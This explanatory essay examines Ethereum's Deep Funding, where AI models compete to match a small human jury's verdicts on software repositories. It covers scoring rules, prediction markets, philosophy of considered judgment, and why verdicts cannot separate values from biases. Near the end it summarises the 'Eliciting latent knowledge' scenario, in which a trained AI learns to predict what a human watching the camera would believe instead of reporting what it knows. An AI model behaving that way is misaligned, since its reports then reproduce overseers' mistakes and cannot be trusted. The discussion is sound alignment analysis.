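# When AI Models Learn to Predict Jurors Instead of the Values Jurors Stand For

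## How a few human verdicts select among competing AI models

Organizations sometimes have to judge thousands of items without a reliable formula. A funder may want to divide money among open-source software projects by how much each one matters, or a platform may want to know which accounts belong to bots. Experts have time to examine only a few dozen cases carefully, or perhaps a few hundred. One family of designs is meant to extend their judgment to the rest using AI. Many AI models score all the items, a small human jury judges some of them, and the models whose scores come closest to the jury's determine the result for every item. The developers call this distilled human judgment.

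A teacher with time to mark only 100 of 1,000 assignments could have several AI models grade all 1,000. The teacher then grades 100, checks which model came closest on those, and uses that model's grades for the whole pile. The people who build the models do not know which 100 the teacher will pick, so a model that does well on a few assignments and guesses at the rest will probably lose.

In this field, a verdict is one juror's answer to one question, and an entrant is a model, trader or team rewarded for matching verdicts.

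In February 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, argued for arrangements in which AI is the engine and humans are the steering wheel. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes the idea as using a limited amount of high-quality human judgment to select or align AI systems, which then make the many decisions humans have no time for. The AI systems compete in an open market, which supporters prefer to a single official model because nobody has to petition the model's owner for a change. Anyone who thinks the current leader is misjudging items can enter another model, which gains influence if it fits the human verdicts more closely. Deep Funding, which divides money among the software repositories Ethereum relies on, put the idea into practice in 2025.

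### From comparisons to weights

Few people could say what percentage of Ethereum's value comes from one piece of software. Deep Funding therefore asks jurors to compare two repositories at a time and say which matters more, with a multiplier for how many times more.

The average of a set of multipliers depends on which way the ratio is written. Suppose one juror says that A matters 4 times as much as B, and another says that B matters 4 times as much as A. Written as A over B, their answers are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125, so A looks about twice as important. Written as B over A, the same answers make B look about twice as important. Averaging the logarithms of the multipliers, called log-ratios, avoids this problem. The logarithms of 4 and 0.25 are equal and opposite, so they average to zero, which means that the two jurors together rate A and B as equally important.

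Log-ratios also make it possible to combine hundreds of scattered comparisons into one scale. Umer Farooq, an entrant, sets out the procedure in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a forum thread where model builders explain their methods. Give each item i an unknown score sᵢ, the logarithm of its weight. If a juror says that item i matters rᵢⱼ times as much as item j, then the difference between the two scores ought to equal log rᵢⱼ, and the misfit for that verdict is

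sᵢ − sⱼ − log rᵢⱼ

A computer searches for the scores that minimize the loss, which is the total penalty for misfit. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the scores have no natural zero. The last step removes this ambiguity by exponentiating each score, which converts it from a logarithm to an ordinary quantity, and dividing each result by their sum so that the weights add up to 1.

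Jurors don't need to compare every pair of repositories. With 98 repositories there are 4,753 possible pairs, more than any jury will get through. But if one juror has compared A with B and another has compared B with C, scores fitted to those comparisons also place A relative to C. This doesn't work for a repository that no juror has compared with anything. An entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found that the 627 comparisons available for training covered only 43 of the 98 repositories, and borrowed scores from projects of the same type for the other 55. Most of a good model's value lies in such guesses, which are also the hardest to check.

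The choice of loss decides how much one strange verdict can do. Squared error, the usual choice, penalizes a misfit of 10 a hundred times as heavily as a misfit of 1, so the fit will bend a long way to accommodate a single extreme answer. Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, treats small and large misfits differently. For a misfit u and a chosen threshold δ, the penalty is

- ½u² when |u| is at most δ
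- δ(|u| − ½δ) when |u| is larger

Up to the threshold, the penalty is the ordinary squared error. Beyond it, the penalty grows linearly with the error, so a larger error no longer gives a verdict more influence on the scores.

An example with three items and invented numbers shows the difference. Two jurors say that A matters 4 times as much as B, and two others say that B matters twice as much as C. A fifth juror compares A with C directly. In base-2 logarithms, where a gap of 1 means a doubling, the first four verdicts put A 2 above B and B 1 above C. A is therefore 3 above C, or 8 times as important. If the fifth juror also answers 8, all five verdicts are consistent, and the scores are 3, 1 and 0. Raising 2 to each score gives 8, 2 and 1, and dividing these by their total of 11 gives the weights in the top row below.

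If the fifth juror answers 16, no set of scores can match every juror, so the fit spreads the error across the answers. It puts A 3.5 above C, between the 3 that the other jurors' answers imply and the 4 that the fifth juror's answer implies. All the errors are small, so with a threshold of 1 the two kinds of loss give the same result, but they differ when the fifth juror answers 1,024.

| Fifth juror: A relative to C | Loss | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
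|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | either | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| 16 times | either | 77% | 16% | 7% |
| 1,024 times | squared | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| 1,024 times | Huber | 81% | 14% | 5% |

Under Huber loss, any answer of 32 or more, even a million, gives the weights in that last row. The outlier still raises A from 73% to 81%, but it no longer overwhelms the other four verdicts.

Real jurors give answers like this. Allan Niemerg, who built the app that collected verdicts for a later Deep Funding round, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that one juror in the earlier trial rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum applications, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing them. That comparison, once reconciled with all the other data, gave Solidity roughly a quarter of the funding. The juror could not have foreseen this because the app did not show how an answer would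 affect the funding. Huber loss is a reasonable defense against one such verdict, but it helps much less if most jurors exaggerate in the same direction, because their answers then agree and none looks like an outlier.

### Paying entrants through a contest

The simplest way to reward entrants is a data science contest with prizes. The organizers release some verdicts for training models and use others to score a public leaderboard, which entrants can see while they revise their models. They keep a third set private and use it to decide the final ranking. Deep Funding's trial used 407 comparisons for training or public validation, and separate private ones for the final ranking.

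Entries can be simple. Some builders rated all the repositories by hand and ran the ratings through a formula. Others trained regressions on stars, forks and similar statistics from the code-hosting site GitHub, or had AI agents review the repositories one at a time. The organizers can accept any of these methods if the resulting weights fit the human verdicts.

The organizers do have to choose how to measure fit. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a contest scored by squared error on log-ratios. The error is the difference between the juror's log-ratio for two repositories and the logarithm of the ratio between the entrant's weights for them. According to entrants in the later GG24 contest, its organizers first used the Huber fit to turn the verdicts into weights, then added up the absolute differences between those weights and the entrant's.

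Scoring by absolute difference and scoring by log-ratio reward different skills. In an invented example, the jury's weights give one repository 20% and another 0.1%, and an entrant predicts 15% and 0.3%. By absolute difference, the first error is 5 percentage points and the second is 0.2, so the entrant can ignore small projects almost entirely. By log-ratio, the second error is much larger because the prediction is three times the jury's weight. A funder who cares mainly about where most of the money goes may be happy with absolute differences, but the maintainers of small projects might not be.

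After scoring, the organizers can adopt the winner's weights or blend the best few. The plan for the 2025 pilot was to blend submissions and divide the prize pool in proportion, so a submission that made up 30% of the blend would take 30% of the prize money. Because entry is free, a builder can submit several different models and collect on whichever turns out to be accurate, a weakness that Yeung and colleagues point out.

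### Paying entrants through a market

Their alternative is a prediction market, in which entrants back their estimates with money. Each repository has a token. When the jury has finished, the token pays out the weight that the jury's verdicts give to that repository, so a weight of 5% means 5 cents on a one-dollar scale. Anyone can exchange a dollar for a full set of tokens, one per repository, and because the weights add up to 1 the full set always pays back exactly a dollar. Profit comes from holding more of the tokens that the market has priced too low. A trader who buys 1,000 tokens at 3 cents spends $30. If the jury's weight turns out to be 5%, the tokens pay $50, and if it is 2%, they pay $20. (These figures are invented too, and they ignore the way a large purchase pushes up the price.)

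The prices are the weights for dividing the money. A trader who knows about only a few repositories can trade in just those, whereas a contest entry has to cover all of them. Submitting ten contradictory models doesn't give the submitter a free chance at a prize, because each model needs a stake and the submitter loses the stakes on the bad ones.

Money then passes down to the software that each repository depends on. A separate market estimates a repository's originality, the share of credit that belongs to its own work. A repository with a weight of 0.1 in a $350,000 round receives $35,000. If its originality is 80%, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. Its developers might try to keep the full $35,000 by bidding the originality price up to 100%. Other traders could then buy the opposite token for almost nothing and profit if the jury settles on 80%, because the token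 would pay 20 cents.

No jury can assess the originality of every project, so those bets count only for repositories that the jurors actually examine, and the rest lapse. Traders who cannot tell which repositories the jurors will examine have a reason to price all of them carefully. This argument requires the choice to be random, or at least hard to guess. But the same design also sends jurors to markets with volatile prices and to markets where somebody has paid for an evaluation. Both are partly predictable, and a trader who can foresee an inspection has less reason to price the other repositories carefully. The inspections are also meant to deter manipulation. Gitcoin, the grants organization that hosts the GG24 round, lets an evaluator's judgment override the market price when manipulation is suspected or volatility is high.

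A market also needs someone to put up money for traders to trade against. In the trial, that came to about $44,000, of which about $38,000 came back, so the information cost roughly $6,000. The right amount is hard to choose. If it is too large, prices barely move from their starting points whatever traders believe, and if it is too small, one modest trade can move them sharply. Either way, the final weights depend partly on a choice unrelated to the merits of the software.

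### The Deep Funding rounds

According to *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the 2025 pilot contest had a deadline of 30 June and a $30,000 prize pool, open only to builders who wrote up their methods. A trial on 45 repositories followed late that year, with expert jurors making 700 comparisons (the public file holds 628). Thirty entries competed, and the winning model's weights determined how the funds were divided. The jurors' verdicts also settled a market in which traders had staked more than $10,000. The next round, known as GG24 because it is part of Gitcoin's 24th series of grants, has $350,000 to allocate among 98 repositories. The trial's winning model helped to choose which repositories could take part and set their opening prices; market prices then determine the shares. By the time of a status report on the round, about 50 evaluators had contributed some 500 evaluations,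 but trades amounted to only $1,500, so market prices may still have mostly reflected the opening prices. Niemerg counted roughly 20 jurors who had completed the whole sequence of questions. A committee of three selects the evaluations with strong enough reasons to count. The organizers planned to end the round when the following series, GG25, concluded, and only then to publish the evaluations, settle the trades and fix the allocations.

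### What the reward is for

The contest and the market both pay entrants for matching the jurors' verdicts rather than a repository's real importance, or weight, which Yeung and colleagues say cannot be measured in practice. They write that a token's expected payout is this true weight plus the jurors' average bias, although they argue that a market can filter out much of the jurors' noise. An entrant that understands jurors therefore does as well as one that understands software when the jurors are right, and better when they are wrong. If the teacher tends to give half a grade extra for neat handwriting, the winning model will probably do the same, including on the 900 assignments that the teacher never opened.

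## What the verdicts are supposed to measure

A model that adds the teacher's extra half grade for neat handwriting is right if it only has to forecast the marks. If the marks should reflect the quality of the work, both the model and the teacher are wrong to add it. A funding jury raises the same problem, and a funder could want its verdicts to measure any of at least four things.

### Four possible targets

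The narrowest target is the verdict that a particular juror will give. Under this target, the juror cannot be wrong, even about a repository they have never used, and only a bad forecast counts as an error. An entrant therefore gains by anticipating the juror's habits, moods and misreadings of the question. The target also includes occasion noise, the variation in one juror's answers to the same question at different times, though nobody can forecast much of it.

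A funder less interested in individuals might aim for the average verdict of the pool, meaning everyone who could have served as a juror. A juror-specific bias, which is one juror's stable leaning away from the rest, now counts as an error, and so does an unlucky draw of jurors. A shared bias, which is an error most of the pool makes in the same direction, does not count because it is part of the average.

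Considered judgment is what a juror would endorse with good information, enough time and knowledge of their own biases. By this standard, most jurors in a pool can be wrong at once. Framing effects, which are changes in the answer caused by wording, order or other features that should not matter, also count as errors. Disagreement between jurors is not always an error. One may care more about security and another about ease of use, and if they still differ after long reflection, the funder needs a rule for combining their views.

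Finally, the jurors may be estimating a fact, such as how much Ethereum's users would lose if a repository disappeared. Even a careful, well-informed jury can get this kind of fact wrong. Yeung and colleagues treat importance as such a fact when they write about a repository's true weight.

In an invented example, one juror says that a compiler matters 32 times as much as a wallet library. The average across the jury pool is 8, which is also what an entrant forecasts. The jurors would settle on 4 after reflection, and the true figure is 2.

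| Target | Right answer | The forecast of 8 is | Is a shared bias an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This juror's verdict | 32 | a quarter of the right answer | No |
| Average verdict of the pool | 8 | exact | No |
| Considered judgment | 4 | double the right answer | Yes |
| Fact about value | 2 | four times the right answer | Yes |

A rival that forecasts 4 does worse than this entrant on the first two rows and better on the last two, and it would lose in a contest.

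### Disagreement in the 2025 contest

The people who ran and entered the 2025 Deep Funding contest disagreed about its goal. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* includes remarks from the committee of five that reviewed the entrants' write-ups. One reviewer called an entry strange because its builder had tried to "do better" than the jurors and seemed to have missed the purpose of the contest, which was to mimic the jurors and so scale up their decisions. Another reviewer wrote that Allan Niemerg's entry, which used a language model to play one persona per juror, was "gaming the system" because the goal was to calculate the weights of repositories.

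If the first reviewer was right about the purpose, Niemerg had done what the contest asked for. The second reviewer conceded that a perfect version of the method could have produced the best model. The committee gave Niemerg a special $500 prize for originality.

Entrants were just as divided. One looked for the weights most consistent with the jurors' aggregate judgments and explicitly chose not to build a psychological profile of each juror. Another, in the later round, put GitHub statistics on a logarithmic scale to imitate how people perceive magnitude. A team from Bhutan asked whether the money should reward past contributions or encourage future ones. If the goal is to encourage future ones, an important but aging project with many competitors should receive less. The two goals require jurors to estimate different facts, and a juror who isn't told which to consider may estimate either.

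The scoring rules favored entrants who learned individual jurors' habits. According to the contest overview that the Bhutan team quoted, the organizers divided each juror's comparisons equally among the training, public and private sets. The final test therefore used verdicts from the same jurors the entrants had already studied.

David Gasquez, whose write-up won one of the contest's main prizes, makes a more basic complaint in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* (2025) that nobody knows whether elaborate systems of this kind produce better weights than a field expert could write down in ten minutes. Even defining "better" is hard. Gasquez proposes scoring every set of weights by its agreement with the jurors' pairwise choices, and always including a simple baseline such as the expert's guess. This would show when a system adds nothing, but it would not expose a shared bias, because weights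 that reproduce the bias would agree with the jurors' choices better than weights that correct it.

The jurors' "ground truth" also depends on the formula that turns their verdicts into weights. In notes on Deep Funding's open problems, Gasquez writes that the choice of formula had a very large effect on the results. The pilot used Huber loss and gave 30% of the total weight to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, where developers propose changes to the network. Jurors did not think weights that large were reasonable. One entrant fitted 374 of the public comparisons by squared error and got 17% for the same repository.

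The jurors answered a series of small questions and then objected to the weights fitted to their answers. Their reaction suggests that the weights didn't closely match their considered judgment, although a surprising weight can still be correct, and a quick "that can't be right" involves little thought.

### Where the idea of considered judgment comes from

The philosopher John Rawls needed a way to decide which moral opinions a theory of justice should start from. He chose considered judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. These people are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. A juror who has never heard of one of the two repositories lacks the ability, one who is rushing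 through a fortieth comparison lacks the opportunity, and one who maintains one of the repositories may lack the desire.

Rawls also proposed setting aside hesitant judgments. A designer might similarly drop verdicts that jurors mark as uncertain. Joseph Raz objected that hesitant judgments are also part of a person's moral outlook, and that reflection can weed out the bad ones later. His objection has some force for juries, because jurors are likely to be least certain about obscure projects. Discarding uncertain verdicts would leave those projects with the least evidence.

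Rawls treats considered judgments as the starting point for reflection. The person looks for general principles that fit them, then revises the judgments or the principles wherever they clash, until the two agree in what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Suppose a juror rates a popular wallet far above a small package for handling dates, but also believes that software matters in proportion to what would break without it. If the juror then learns that hundreds of other programs depend on the package, they can raise its rating or amend the principle, perhaps by ignoring damage that a competent programmer could repair in an afternoon. In the demanding version that Rawls favored, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant background knowledge, which for a juror would include what psychologists know about biased judgment. Considered judgment as a target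 for a jury has to include some of this revision, because jurors who learn about their own biases will sometimes change their answers.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes the same ambition through an imaginary adviser. Railton supposes that a person, A, gains complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons flawlessly about how to get what he wants. He calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's position. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton asks what A+ would want for A because A+ may want quite different things for himself. For instance, A+ has no use for more information because he already has all of it.

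A juror's adviser would know which programs depend on which, and that this juror overrates whatever tool they used that morning. The considered judgment is the verdict the adviser would want the juror to give. Railton was writing about what is good for a person, so applying his account to jurors is an analogy, but it helps separate the last two targets in the table. In Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and the adviser's wishes follow from those facts. Considered judgment would then be evidence of facts that don't depend on it. On a rival view, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, a thing is valuable to a person because an idealized version of that person would value it, so there is no separate fact for the idealized judgment to get wrong.

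### Can reflection settle the answer?

The same person may arrive at different values depending on how they reflect. Rawls acknowledged that both the starting judgments and the course of reflection can affect the principles a person ends up with. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on them too. It is unclear whether proper reflection includes reading the book, though the former altruist would say that it does after reading it.

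A juror who reads about a catastrophic compiler bug and then looks at the wallet's user numbers may settle on a higher multiplier than one who sees the same two documents in the opposite order. Expertise may not prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which order and framing affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. Railton suggests working out what A+ would want through a series of small changes in belief, but concedes that this assumes the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which is a big "if". Giving people information may also change the preferences it was supposed to reveal.

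T. M. Scanlon replies that we should find the point where two lines of reflection diverged and ask whether the reasoning in one was worse there. If not, the two conclusions may be equally justified, and Scanlon sees nothing damaging in that. Carlsmith adds that idealized selves who differ on many things can still agree on a great deal, since hardly any of them would, for example, devote their lives to eating bricks.

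This reply works well in easy cases but poorly in close ones. Suppose jurors who receive the same material in different orders settle on multipliers between 3 and 6. A verdict of 999 is then an error whichever order is best. But if one entrant forecasts 4 and another 5, considered judgment gives no reason to prefer either. A funder who knew the width of that range would know how small a difference between entrants is worth rewarding.

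Someone also has to choose the conditions for reflection. Philosophers who base value on people's responses rarely count every actual response, as Enoch notes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, so they need a reason for privileging some of them. For judgments about the time of day, the reason is obvious, because the ideal judge is whoever gets the time right. A funder who thinks importance is a fact can give the same kind of reason, at least for facts that someone can check, but a funder who treats considered judgment as the standard has nothing to check it against.

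Carlsmith considers two answers to the question of who should choose the conditions for idealized reflection. The actual person could choose them, but people are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. The idealized person could choose them, but that is circular, like asking a group to use the best voting procedure to choose the best voting procedure. It also isn't enough that the person approves of the process afterward, since a thoroughly brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing.

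A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests taking small steps, each supporting the next, and starting with whatever is most obviously broken. The commenter admits that even the early steps involve value judgments and that the method eventually runs into hard questions. A jury may never reach those questions. Its organizers can describe what each repository does, let jurors skip the ones they don't know, and warn them about order effects. Jurors can approve these steps before anyone knows how the steps will change the weights. Whoever writes the descriptions still has considerable power over the outcome, but leaving them out is also a choice about the conditions under which jurors judge, because jurors would then rely on what they already know, and they probably know more about the famous projects.

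### Why verdicts alone cannot separate values from biases

Even with a clever model and a great many ordinary verdicts, it is hard to extract the considered judgment a funder may want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealized version of this problem in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He supposed that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that we must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, though he called it "easy" because it removes the limits of scarce data and slow computers.

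Modelers normally make progress by fitting the data more closely, but a model that fits a person's behavior perfectly also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a model needs an account of which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and a closer fit doesn't provide one. The usual accounts crudely assume that people choose at random with a tendency toward the better options, or that the recorded choices contain random noise. Real human errors have far more structure, and Christiano doubts that describing them all would be any easier than describing human behavior as a whole.

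Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, in which people behave fairly rationally and a crude account of error is about right. A driver's destination is usually obvious, so an observer can recognize a wrong turn as a detour, but there is no comparable way to recognize a wrong multiplier when a juror compares two repositories. In this respect, the jury's task is closer to setting policy, for which Christiano considers the crude approach inadequate, even though the juror only has to give a number.

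Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result that makes the difficulty precise. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and contains all the person's biases. If π is the behavior, then

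p(R) = π

An observer knows π, which is every verdict a juror would give, and wants to find R, which is what the juror values. The process p turns those values into the number the juror enters.

Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any values, some planner connects the two. The one-line proof is that a planner can produce the behavior π regardless of the values. The behavior therefore rules out no values, so whatever an observer does on the person's behalf, the person might have values for which the resulting loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

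Two items are enough to see the problem. A juror says that the compiler matters 4 times as much as the wallet library, and a funder wants to divide money between them according to what the juror values. All of these invented explanations fit:

| What the juror values | How the juror arrives at a verdict | Verdict | Compiler's proper share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler 4 times as much | Reports it accurately | 4 | 80% |
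| Compiler 2 times as much | Doubles the ratio in favor of the more famous project | 4 | 67% |
| Both equally | Quadruples the ratio in favor of the more famous project | 4 | 50% |
| Library 4 times as much | Reports the opposite | 4 | 20% |

Asking the same question a thousand times would average out the occasion noise and leave all four explanations standing. Comparisons with other repositories would not help either. Suppose that each repository i has a value score sᵢ and also receives a bonus bᵢ for fame, both on a logarithmic scale. The juror's log-ratios are then

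log rᵢⱼ = (sᵢ + bᵢ) − (sⱼ + bⱼ)

Fitting scores to the verdicts recovers only the sums sᵢ + bᵢ, up to the arbitrary constant. Subtracting any set of bonuses from these sums leaves values that, combined with those bonuses, fit the verdicts equally well.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a pair of values and planner. They construct three absurd pairs. In the first, the person values nothing, and the planner produces the behavior. In the second, the person values doing exactly what they do and always takes the most valued action. The third reverses those values and has the person always take the least valued action. A program for any of these pairs needs little more than a description of the behavior. Every other explanation must also contain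 enough information to generate the behavior, so none can be much shorter.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify the size of each bias, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, and their proofs assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Under that assumption, simplicity can't even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If −p is the planner that acts on the negative of whatever values it is given, then −p(−R) = p(R). The two reversals cancel and add almost nothing to the program's length.

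The absurd pair that should concern a funder is the one in which people value whatever they do. It corresponds to the first row of the table, where the juror has no biases. A modeler who prefers simple explanations will tend to assume that the verdicts accurately reflect the juror's values.

### Whether further assumptions can break the tie

People do distinguish one another's values from their mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient. One such assumption is that people who answer a question are usually trying to say what they think. This rules out the last row of the table, but it does not help with the second and third, which are the ones a funder might actually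 dispute with a juror.

A more specific assumption can make it possible to correct a bias. Suppose the juror says the compiler matters 4 times as much as the library when the compiler appears first on the screen, but only twice as much when the library appears first. Assume that screen position should not matter and that it shifts the answer by the same factor in either direction. In base-2 logarithms the answers are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, so the corrected multiplier is about 2.8 and the compiler's share falls from 80% to 74%. The size of the shift can be calculated from the verdicts, but calling it a bias requires the assumption. Without it, someone could insist that the juror thinks more clearly when the compiler comes first and that 4 is correct. The correction does not remove any bonus for fame, because the assumption concerns only position.

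Assumptions can also be wrong. A designer who regards fame as a bias might halve every multiplier that favors the more famous project. This corrects the compiler's share from 80% to 67% if the second row of the table is true. But if the first row is true, perhaps because the compiler became famous by being indispensable, 80% was already right and the change introduces an error of the same size. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a mistaken model of what someone values can lead to disastrous decisions made with great confidence. Removing the influence of screen position is fairly safe because few jurors would defend it, but they may reasonably disagree about whether fame should count.

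A second kind of evidence, such as the answer a juror gives after deliberating with others, can separate values from bias only if we assume that later answers deserve more trust. Without that assumption, a change from 4 to 2 doesn't show that the juror really values the compiler twice as much and that the rest was bias. Christiano's table already includes what the person would say after every possible conversation, so the later answer is one more piece of behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that later answers are more trustworthy. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. People are also partly blind to their own biases.

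These findings count against accepting a juror's second thoughts automatically, but some second thoughts deserve more trust than others. Lonnie-Plus has authority over Lonnie because he knows about the dehydration. A juror who moves from 4 to 2 after learning that three hundred programs depend on the library has a similar claim to trust, because the juror can name the fact that changed the score. A juror who makes the same move after hearing only that a respected colleague disagreed has a much weaker claim.

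## What a model rewarded for matching verdicts learns

Several errors can separate a juror's verdict from the juror's considered judgment, and an entrant gains by predicting some of them but not others. On a logarithmic scale they add up:

verdict = considered judgment + shared bias + juror-specific bias + framing effect + occasion noise

Suppose a juror would say on reflection that a compiler matters 1.5 times as much as a wallet library, but enters 6. The whole pool overrates famous projects, which raises 1.5 to 2.25. This juror works on compilers and doubles the figure to 4.5. The compiler appeared first on the screen, which adds a fifth, and the juror's generous mood adds another tenth and brings the answer to about 6. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are all invented.)

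Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use a similar equation for people who label data for machine learning, in which each label is a true value plus three errors. The first comes from the item and can mislead everybody, as in "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar allows either the bird or the cage to be the one that talks. The second is the annotator's stable tendency, and the third varies with circumstances such as hunger or a noisy room. Their equation has no separate term for framing, but a jury's organizers need one because they choose the wording and the order.

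Chew and colleagues also describe a version for subjective tasks, such as spotting hate speech, in which each annotator has their own true value. That version sometimes suits a funding jury better, because a leaning that survives long reflection is part of the juror's considered judgment. An entrant doesn't need to know whether a stable leaning is a value or a bias, since it is equally useful for forecasting either way. The equation helps in working out what entrants have reason to learn, but it can't be used to separate value from bias in a juror's verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that verdicts alone aren't enough to do this.

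### The best forecast includes the bias

Let V be the verdict as a log-ratio, x the entrant's forecast and I everything the entrant knows. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(V − x)² | I] = Var(V | I) + (E[V | I] − x)²

The variance is the spread in the verdict that remains after the entrant has used all its information, and no choice of x can reduce it. The other part is zero when x equals E[V | I], the entrant's expected verdict given that information. The best forecast therefore includes every bias the entrant can predict.

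A worked example shows how much this penalizes an honest entrant. The considered multiplier is 1.5, a log-ratio of 0.405. A shared bias adds another 0.405, so the average verdict is 0.811, or a multiplier of 2.25. One of four equally likely jurors will decide, and their offsets from the average are +0.9, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.7, which have a variance of 0.35. Occasion noise has a variance of 0.25. Every juror sees the same wording, so the shared bias already includes any framing effect.

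An entrant who knows which juror will decide can predict everything except the occasion noise, so their expected error is 0.25. One who knows only the pool also can't predict the differences between jurors, which raises the error to 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. An entrant who reports the considered judgment also misses the shared bias, which adds 0.405² = 0.16 and brings the error to 0.76.

| Entrant's forecast | Expected squared error against the verdict | Average squared distance from considered judgment | Compiler's share |
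|---|---|---|---|
| The deciding juror's usual verdict | 0.25 | 0.51 | 53% to 85%, depending on the juror |
| The pool's average verdict | 0.60 | 0.16 | 69% |
| The considered judgment | 0.76 | 0 | 60% |

The entrants rank in opposite orders on the two columns of errors. With $100,000 to divide between the two projects, the pool forecaster would give the compiler about $9,000 more than the jurors would endorse on reflection, but would still beat the entrant who got the division right.

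The same arithmetic appears in the psychology of judgment, where mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, as Daniel Kahneman explains in Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. In the example, that is 0.16 + 0.60 = 0.76, the average squared distance of the verdicts from considered judgment. Kahneman would count this as the jurors' error, but the contest counts it against the entrant who reported what they would have said on reflection. Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023) notes that *Noise*, which Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, cautions against applying the equation to evaluative judgments, because error requires a true value. Applying it here means accepting considered judgment as the true value.

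A different scoring rule would change the best forecast without removing the bias. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that squared error rewards the mean of the outcomes a forecaster expects, while absolute error rewards the median. In the paper's simulation of a volatile asset, a forecaster who knew the process and always reported the true mean scored 0.97 on absolute error, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a pessimist who forecast 0.05 every day. A forecaster who knew both the process and the scoring rule reported the median and scored 0.86.

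In the jury example, if occasion noise is bell-shaped, scoring forecasts by absolute error on log-ratios would lower the best pool forecast from 2.25 to about 2.1. That is still far above 1.5, because a shared bias shifts the whole distribution of verdicts, including its median.

Entrants in the 2025 pilot could see what the contest rewarded. One of them, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, chose to skip the usual step of describing the repositories and fitted the scores that minimized the contest's squared error. This procedure treats a juror's verdict the same way whether the reasons behind it are good or bad.

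Researchers in AI alignment worry about the same incentive on a larger scale. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and answers questions about whether the diamond is safe. People train it on their own answers. The system could learn to report what its internal model of the vault implies, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would conclude. If any training answer is wrong, training favors the second strategy, which copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the two strategies can be hard to tell apart even when every training answer is right. A funding jury with a shared bias keeps making the same mistake, which gives a model that predicts the jurors a steady advantage.

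### How much disagreement is predictable

The gap between 0.60 and 0.25 in the example is the reward for knowing individual jurors. In practice, its size depends on how much of the disagreement among experts comes from stable habits. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) examined 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to published biomedical papers. In its simplest model, differences in the experts' generosity explained 26% of the variation in ratings, and differences between papers explained 18%.

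They then used the tags that experts attach to papers, such as "New Finding" or "Good for Teaching", and let each expert weight kinds of paper differently. Individual experts' generosity and weightings now explained 61% of the variation, while papers and journals together explained 7%. Much of what had looked like random noise was a consistent pattern in individual experts. When the researchers shuffled the tag data at random, the share explained by individual weightings fell from 49% to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility can't account for the original 49%.

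An entrant would probably capture less than this, because the same expert chose both the tags and the rating. The tags therefore already contain part of that expert's opinion, and an entrant has to forecast without them. The experts also chose which papers to review, and they had only three grades, from "Good" to "Exceptional". Even so, the study makes it hard to dismiss disagreement between jurors as random noise.

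Ward and colleagues conclude that the problem is noise rather than bias, since the authors' gender and the location of their institutions explained less than 1% of the variation. That conclusion covers only the biases they measured, and an error that every expert makes does not show up as a difference between experts. Papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* received some of the highest ratings, which could reflect better papers, a shared bias toward famous journals, or both.

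An entrant in a funding contest submits one set of weights, so they can't give the compiler 85% for one juror and 53% for another. Knowing the jurors therefore helps only if the entrant can guess which comparisons each juror will judge. If the compiler enthusiast is likely to judge most of the comparisons that involve compilers, for example, the entrant can raise the compilers' weights to match that juror's preferences.

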